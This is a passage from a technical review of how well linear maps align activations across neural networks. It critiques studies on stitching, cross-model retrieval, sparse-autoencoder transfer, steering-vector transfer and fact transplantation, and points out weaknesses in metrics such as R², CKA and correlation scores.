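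Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear alignment appears only in the last one or two layers. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports the best retrieval in the middle layers, which Gabriel and colleagues call "individual". These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things on different kinds of models.

Gorbett and Jana fitted their ridge maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. They passed the mapped activations to the target's output head and counted correct answers on 100 new questions.

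| Depth | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, a half and three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One block before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last block | 70% | 58% |

Guessing among four letters would score about 25%. The combined model scored zero because it produced fragments of rare words instead of valid answers. Even a perfect map might give this result, because the output head normally receives last-layer activations and would instead receive Llama's middle-layer activations. The sweep lacks a control that passes Llama's own middle activations to its output head. If that also scored zero, the sweep would provide no evidence about alignment in the middle layers.

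Other evidence suggests that linear maps do work at half depth. Ognev and colleagues report an average R² of 0.61 there, also using single tokens and models from different families, so neither pooling nor the choice of families can explain the zeros. The most likely cause is the scoring method.

The other two studies are more alike, since both average over tokens and test retrieval after a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that retrieval accuracy peaked at 98% for English paired with French, 99% with Russian, 98% with Chinese and 92% with Arabic, all at layer 6 or 8 of 12. Gabriel and colleagues found at most 40% accuracy between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the layers, even with only 32 candidates instead of thousands.

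Part of the difference may come from what the models have to output. An English model and a French model must predict different words, so their last layers may match less well than their middle ones. Gabriel and colleagues' five models all predict mostly English text, and similar outputs favour a linear relation between final layers. This would explain why one study finds a decline towards the last layers and the other a rise, but not why the middle layers match so poorly in Gabriel and colleagues' study.

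Pooling could explain some of that. Gabriel and colleagues average over all tokens with equal weight, including the first, whose vector is enormous in the middle layers of three of their transformers. If the first vector is always the same and has length 1,000, it contributes 100 to the average for a text of ten tokens and 50 for a text of twenty, so the largest differences between averages reflect the length of the text. The same text can also have a different number of tokens under different tokenizers. The cross-lingual study instead weights each token by its position, which gives the first of ten tokens 2% of the total weight instead of 10%.

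Retrieval with a rotation is especially error-prone when a few directions dominate. Suppose two large directions correspond exactly, but the source doubles the first and halves the second. The target vector (10, 10) then corresponds to the source vector (20, 5). Their cosine is 0.86, but an unrelated target vector (8, 2) has a cosine of 1 with the source vector and is retrieved instead. A general linear map can undo the stretching, which is consistent with the much better scores of the pairwise maps at these depths.

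Two observations support this account. In Mamba, which has no attention sink, the two largest directions hold only 10–20% of the variance in the middle layers, compared with at least 98% in the transformers. Shang and colleagues also averaged over tokens, but they whitened the activations before comparing them so that no direction could dominate, and found good agreement between the activations of language models from different families across a broad range of middle and deep layers.

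CKA also depends on which models are compared. Among the cross-lingual study's own models, which share one architecture and training recipe, it was roughly level from the first layer to the last. When the study compared its English model with Pythia-160M, another English model of the same width and depth, CKA was high at the first and last layers and low in the middle. Both comparisons used the same pooling and metric, so the difference must come from the models. The dip could mean that different training recipes lead to different intermediate computations. It could also be another effect of large directions, since CKA gives them even more weight than R² does and the larger Pythia model had an attention sink.

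The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that linear alignment exists only at the end of the network. It is still unclear whether two models with different training recipes are less alike in their middle layers than in their final ones. A useful test would be to compute held-out R² and retrieval at every depth for one such pair, leaving out the first token, with and without whitening.

### The main results side by side

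| Models | Study | Layers and fitting data | Map | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before and after fine-tuning | Shang and colleagues | Deep layers | Whitening and rotation | Displacement cosine 0.72 | 1.0 before fine-tuning |
| Vision networks, different seeds | Kapoor and colleagues | All depths | Reordering, rotation, regression | Rotation nearly matches regression | Reordering is lower but above chance |
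| Nine runs of Pythia-70m | McCann | All sites, one batch | Rotation | Autoencoder score 0.85 to 0.99 | −2.11 to 0.75 without rotation |
| Llama 1B to 3B | Informal study | Last layers, 10,000 texts | Ridge | Next token right 58.9% | 63.4% on the target's own activations |
| Gemma 2B to Qwen 1.5B | Informal study | Late layers, 10,000 texts | Ridge | Next token right 4.9% | 75.3% on the target's own activations |
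| English model and four others | *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* | Layers 6 and 8 of 12, about 4,000 sentences | Rotation | Retrieval 92–99% | Far lower without a map |
| Four transformers and Mamba | Gabriel and colleagues | Final layer, 128 texts | Pairwise linear; common rotation | Retrieval 82–85%; 91–93% | Chance 3% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | Gorbett and Jana | Six depths, 1.55 million tokens | Ridge | 0% up to three quarters depth, 58–70% at the end | Unmodified models score 70% and 58% |
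| Vision model and language model | Shang and colleagues | 10,000 captioned photographs | Whitening and rotation | Displacement cosine 0.31 | Near 0 for untrained networks |
| 101 pairs of image encoders | Hoy and colleagues | Output vectors, about 13,100 objects | Ridge on 256 components | Neighbour overlap 0.11 | 0.05 without a map, 0.003 by chance |

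## Whether mapped activations work inside the other model

A direct test of a mapped activation is to substitute it for the target model's own activation and run the remaining layers. The result can be much better or much worse than R² suggests, because later layers don't weight directions by their variance.

### Why prediction error and function can differ

Suppose the target's activations have two uncorrelated directions, y₁ with variance 99 and y₂ with variance 1, and the next step computes 0.1y₁ + 3y₂. The output's variance is 0.01 × 99 + 9 × 1 = 9.99, of which y₁ contributes only 0.99.

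| Map | R² on the activations | R² on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts y₁ exactly and y₂ as its mean | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Predicts y₂ exactly and y₁ as its mean | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If C is the covariance matrix of a map's errors and the readout multiplies activations by a vector v, the output's mean squared error is vᵀCv. R² depends on C only through its trace, which does not depend on v.

The best unpenalised affine map is the same however we weight the directions, so with enough data no other affine map would have a smaller squared error on this output. In that case the map is fine, and R² is a poor guide to how well it will work. But a rotation or a ridge map may lose accuracy in a low-variance direction that the readout needs.

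The best affine map can also produce activations that the target model never does, and the target's later nonlinear layers may respond to them unpredictably. Suppose a target unit is always 1 or −1, and the source holds the same value plus independent noise that is also 1 or −1. The best affine map halves the source value, so its predictions are 1, 0 or −1. Half of them are 0, a value the target unit never takes.

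### Maps fitted to activations and maps trained on a task

Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching method became more widely used after 2021, when groups led by Adrián Csiszárik and Yamini Bansal both published studies of it. Gorbett and Jana credit Bansal's group with arguing that stitching tests whether representations can be used interchangeably, while scores such as CKA test only whether their geometry is similar.

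How convincing the test is depends on how the researchers obtained the joining map. They can fit it to paired activations, as in the earlier sections, or freeze both networks and train the map to lower the combined network's loss on a task. Training on the task can create a function that the two models never shared.

Suppose a target classifies inputs by the sign of y₁ + y₂. On real inputs, y₁ is unrelated to the correct label and y₂ is always zero, so the target performs at chance. The source has a unit that equals the label. A map trained on the task can write this unit into y₂, which makes the combined network always right. A map fitted to activations would predict zero for both units, because neither varies with the label.

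Training on the task can produce a combined system that outperforms each of its models. Armstrong and colleagues connected five frozen language models with trained linear maps. Three small models read a question, and the maps combine their activations into one 1,024-dimensional vector. The system expands this vector to the width of each of two larger models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, and mixes it into their residual streams. A trained output layer then picks an answer from the larger models' activations. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the system scored 87.3%, compared with 75.9% for the best single model and 79.1% for a majority vote.

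This result is useful, but it is weak evidence that the models represent the same things. The trained output layer may also account for much of the gain. Removing any one of the three small models lowered the score by at most 1.6 percentage points, while removing Phi-3-mini lowered it by 7.8. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a classifier of similar size on Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations, and it scored 78.2%. A classifier trained on Phi-3-mini and Mistral without the injected vector would show more directly what the connections between models add.

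The receiving models' accuracy hardly changed when the injected vector made up between 10% and 50% of the mixture, but at 75% it fell to 24.4%, about what guessing among four answers would give.

### Running the rest of the target model

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took three model families and, for each, trained one affine map from a smaller model's activations to a larger model's and another in the opposite direction. They minimised squared error on web text, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. They then ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the resulting activations, and passed them through the later layers of the other to measure the next-token loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token).

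| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six combinations still predict text far better than chance. For GPT-2, guessing uniformly among its 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The maps connect the models at points between about a third and four fifths of the way through their layers, so linear maps can transfer usable information well before the output.

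Chen and colleagues describe the losses as close to those of the original models and limited by the weaker one. That description fits GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium, but the other five combinations had higher losses than either model alone. Going from the small Gemma model to the large one raised the loss by 0.92 over the large model's own, which means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average.

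They report these changes as percentages of the original loss, from 8% to 39%, which don't tell us how much of the useful information was lost. A better score compares the loss with the result of replacing every activation by the mean:

share of damage avoided = (L_mean − L_mapped) / (L_mean − L_own)

If mean replacement gave a loss of 8 in the larger Gemma model, the mapped activations would avoid (8 − 3.28)/(8 − 2.36), or 84%, of the damage. Ognev and colleagues' shared code reached 94% on this kind of score.

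Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. This doesn't show that the mapped activations work inside the large model, because the test runs none of the large model's layers. Even an arbitrary map into a wider space can be perfectly reversible.

### Transferring a sparse autoencoder

Affine maps can also transfer a whole sparse autoencoder from a small model to a large one. We map the large model's activation to the small model's space, apply the small model's autoencoder, and map the reconstruction back. Both maps are affine, so they merge with the encoder and decoder to form a new autoencoder for the large model.

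Chen and colleagues measured how much variance the reconstruction left unexplained and how much next-token loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. Each cell gives the value for the original autoencoder in the small model, then the value for the transferred one in the large model.

| Models | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.17, then 0.52 | 0.36, then 2.16 |
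| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11, then 0.39 | 0.08, then 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21, then 0.42 | 0.50, then 0.85 |

The transferred autoencoder leaves slightly less variance unexplained in GPT-2 than in Gemma but raises the loss more. The models may differ in how sensitive they are to reconstruction errors, so we can't compare the usefulness of two reconstructions by their unexplained variance alone. Part of the reconstruction error is unavoidable because the transferred autoencoder can't write to more dimensions than the small model has.

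The transferred version is still a good starting point for further training. In Pythia, starting from it took 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

To compare how different kinds of features transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called features structural if they were active on every version, and semantic otherwise. They then compared each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction in the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly.

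A feature's effect can also change in the new model. One feature in GPT-2 small makes a later attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) attend more to the first token. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another.

### Steering with a transferred vector

Steering is a less demanding test, because the target model keeps its own activation and only one direction has to transfer. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma 2 respond in a given language, then mapped them between the 2B and 9B models. The table shows how often the models responded in the intended language across 163 prompts. Without steering, that share was at most 1%.

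| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B vector | 2B with the 9B vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% | 48% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% | 2% |

German vectors transfer almost perfectly and Czech vectors hardly at all, although both models respond to their own Czech vectors. Transfer works better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English web pages used to fit the maps. If few pages are in Czech, the directions that distinguish it from other languages have little variance in the fitting data, so a map can fit them poorly with almost no effect on its pooled R².

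The French results show that a model's own vector isn't always a good standard of comparison. The 9B model's French vector barely worked in the 9B model but worked well in the 2B model, so it carries usable information about French. It probably worked poorly in its own model because of how the researchers applied it there, perhaps because of the strength they chose.

Bello and colleagues also mapped steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, trying to make the larger model write in capital letters, mention dogs or continue in French. The dog vector worked in their example, turning a passage about religion into one about a dog-catcher and fleas. Steering was more effective when the map took the small model's sparse-autoencoder coefficients as input instead of its activations. In this case, the map that steered better also predicted the larger model's activations slightly better, with a validation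 loss of 5.4 against 5.9.

One detail of their method could distort the transferred vectors. A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so the map's constant shift should cancel:

(Wx₁ + b) − (Wx₂ + b) = W(x₁ − x₂)

Chen and colleagues leave out the offset b, but Bello and colleagues add it to each mapped vector, which gives every transferred vector the same extra component regardless of the behaviour.

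Bello and colleagues' larger test used 13 sets of two-answer questions, covering traits such as openness and narcissism. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer with its own steering vector and with the transferred one. The average correlations between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

These correlations are weak evidence of successful transfer. Suppose the unsteered model's preferences for three questions are −3, 0 and 3. If its own vector adds 1 to each and the transferred vector subtracts 1, the vectors have opposite effects but the correlation is still 1. It would also be 1 if neither vector did anything. The mean squared differences are small, between 0.005 and 0.096, which rules out large opposite effects but not two vectors that both do very little. Comparing the average change in preference from each vector and from a random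 vector of the same length would settle this.

### Reading one model's answer through another's output head

The last layer is the easiest place to connect two models, because only a linear readout follows it. In one test, Gorbett and Jana trained a linear classifier on vectors from one text-embedding model, the target, and applied it to vectors mapped from another. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, accuracy was about 99% on the target's own vectors and fell by at most 0.3 percentage points on the mapped ones. The predicted category depends on at most 13 directions in the target's space, so the map could be inaccurate along almost all the others without affecting this result.

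Accuracy was much lower when Gorbett and Jana fitted the maps on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. On DBpedia it ranged from 54% to 80%, depending on the pair of models. These maps lost much of the information the DBpedia classifier used, although Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task.

They also applied the exam-question test described earlier to the final layers of five pairs of language models, in both directions.

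| Source | Target head | Source alone | Target alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Llama3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemma3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

Gorbett and Jana call transfer asymmetric because mapping from a strong model to a weak one gives better results than the reverse. Most of this asymmetry arises because stronger models answer more questions correctly. All ten combinations they tested scored between 0 and 14 points below their source, whichever head they used. The exact losses are uncertain because the test used only 100 questions. Llama3-8B with Qwen's head scored 48% in one run and 58% in another.

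A combination can outperform the target even though the map was fitted only to activations. Suppose a target unit should be 1 or −1 to indicate the right answer, but has the wrong sign at random 40% of the time. Source activations that always encode the right answer can't predict these errors, so the best map predicts 0.2 times the correct sign. A readout that uses only the sign is then right every time instead of 60% of the time, although R² is only 0.04.

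Generating longer text is harder. On general instructions, two AI judges gave the best combinations scores of 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10. The larger models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model many times smaller, scored 4.0. Small errors add up over a long response. If each token had a 2% chance of ruining the response, only about 8% of 128-token responses would be intact.

Among 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. Different tokenizers give the models different next tokens to predict, so tokenizer overlap plausibly affects text quality, but it can't fully explain the scores. Mistral-Nemo with Qwen2.5-14B's head scored 4.1 and the reverse combination scored 1.9, although the overlap is the same in both directions. Llama-3.2-1B has the same tokenizer as Llama-3-8B but scored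 only 1.8 with that model's head.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tests whether a rotation can transfer a specific fact from an English model to a German one. The researchers run the English model on "The capital of France is" and record its activations at the last token of "France". They rotate these activations into the German model's space and insert them, from a chosen layer onward, at the name of a different country in the equivalent German prompt. They count the transfer as successful if it raises the German model's probability of answering "Paris".

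The rotation succeeded in 66–85% of cases when the receiving language was French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. Inserting the receiving model's own activations for the other country succeeded in 76–98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations did even worse. The researchers had fitted the rotation on sentence averages and did not refit it for this task.

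The method makes the results look somewhat better than they are. A tiny rise in probability counts as a success, even if the model would still give its original answer. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language partly by how well the rotation worked. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate from English to German was 80% instead of 85%.

They repeated the fixed-layer test with other kinds of facts, again from English to German.

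| Fact | German model's own activation | Rotated English activation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City to country | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Country to continent | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Landmark to city | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work to author | 55% | 47% | 17% |

The random-vector column is a better baseline than 50%. For continents, random vectors succeed only 5% of the time, so the rotation's 53% is well above chance. The rotation also beat random vectors for composers and inventors, but those results are less certain because each category has only 56 pairs.

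The rotation worked here even though its R² at layer 8 was at most 0.38 across four language pairs. The affine map had lower squared error but was worse at transferring facts. It raised the probabilities of both capitals, often raising the original capital's more. The researchers attribute this to activations that were too large.

The change from sentence averages to single tokens could explain this. Suppose the source's sentence averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one direction, and the target's have a standard deviation of 1 along the corresponding direction. The affine map then multiplies values along that direction by ten. Among single tokens, the source's standard deviation might be 1, so the mapped values would have a standard deviation of 10. A rotation can't amplify anything, so it is safer on inputs unlike those used for fitting. Refitting both maps on single tokens would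 test this explanation.

### Exchanging activations between protein-folding models

Lu and colleagues also moved activations between their protein-folding models. They took the pairwise vectors of a protein segment that folds into a hairpin, inserted them into ESMFold while it was folding a protein with a helix in that position, and counted how often the helix became a hairpin.

| Source of the inserted vectors | Approximate R² of the map into ESMFold | Highest rate of hairpins |
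|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | No map needed | 22% |
| OpenFold | 0.9 | 15% |
| Boltz-1 | 0.75 | 10% |

The map with the higher R² also had the larger effect, though two maps are too few to establish a relationship. Vectors from the other models worked only in ESMFold's late layers, where its own vectors also work. The researchers measured all three rates only on protein pairs where replacing ESMFold's activations in every layer had already changed the structure, which was about 40% of the original pairs.

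Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are functionally interchangeable, but creating hairpins might require only a small part of each vector. In late layers, a linear readout predicts the distance between two amino acids with an R² of about 0.9, and pushing the vectors along the readout's direction alone was enough to create hairpins in all three models. A map that preserved little besides distance might therefore pass this test. Transferring only the distance component, and then everything except it, would show how much the rest of the vector contributes.

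### Fitting the map by its effect

These studies don't establish how closely R² tracks behaviour, because they compare different targets, tasks and layers. A better test would fit many maps into one layer of one target, varying the map family and the amount of data. It would measure R² and the share of damage avoided for each map on the same held-out text. Even a strong relationship on ordinary text might not hold for a behaviour that depends on a rare or low-variance direction, as Czech steering may.

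Model Alignment Search fits the alignment by its causal effect instead of by R². Researchers choose a variable that both models should represent, such as how many items they have counted so far. The method learns a linear transformation of each model's activations that separates the part carrying this variable from the rest. It replaces that part in one model with the corresponding part from the other, then continues running the receiving model. Training adjusts the transformations until the receiving model behaves as though the variable had the other model's value.

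In the example at the start of this section, this approach would favour y₂, which has the larger effect on the output, even though y₁ has 99 times as much variance. It also leaves the rest of the target's activation in place, so the map doesn't have to reproduce everything that later layers need.

However, like stitching trained on a task, this kind of fitting can find a way to control the target that has little to do with how the target normally works. We can check for this by testing held-out values of the variable and by repeating the procedure with an untrained source. We can also check whether the inserted activations resemble ones the target produces on real inputs. This last check would expose the problem in the earlier example, where y₂ was always zero.
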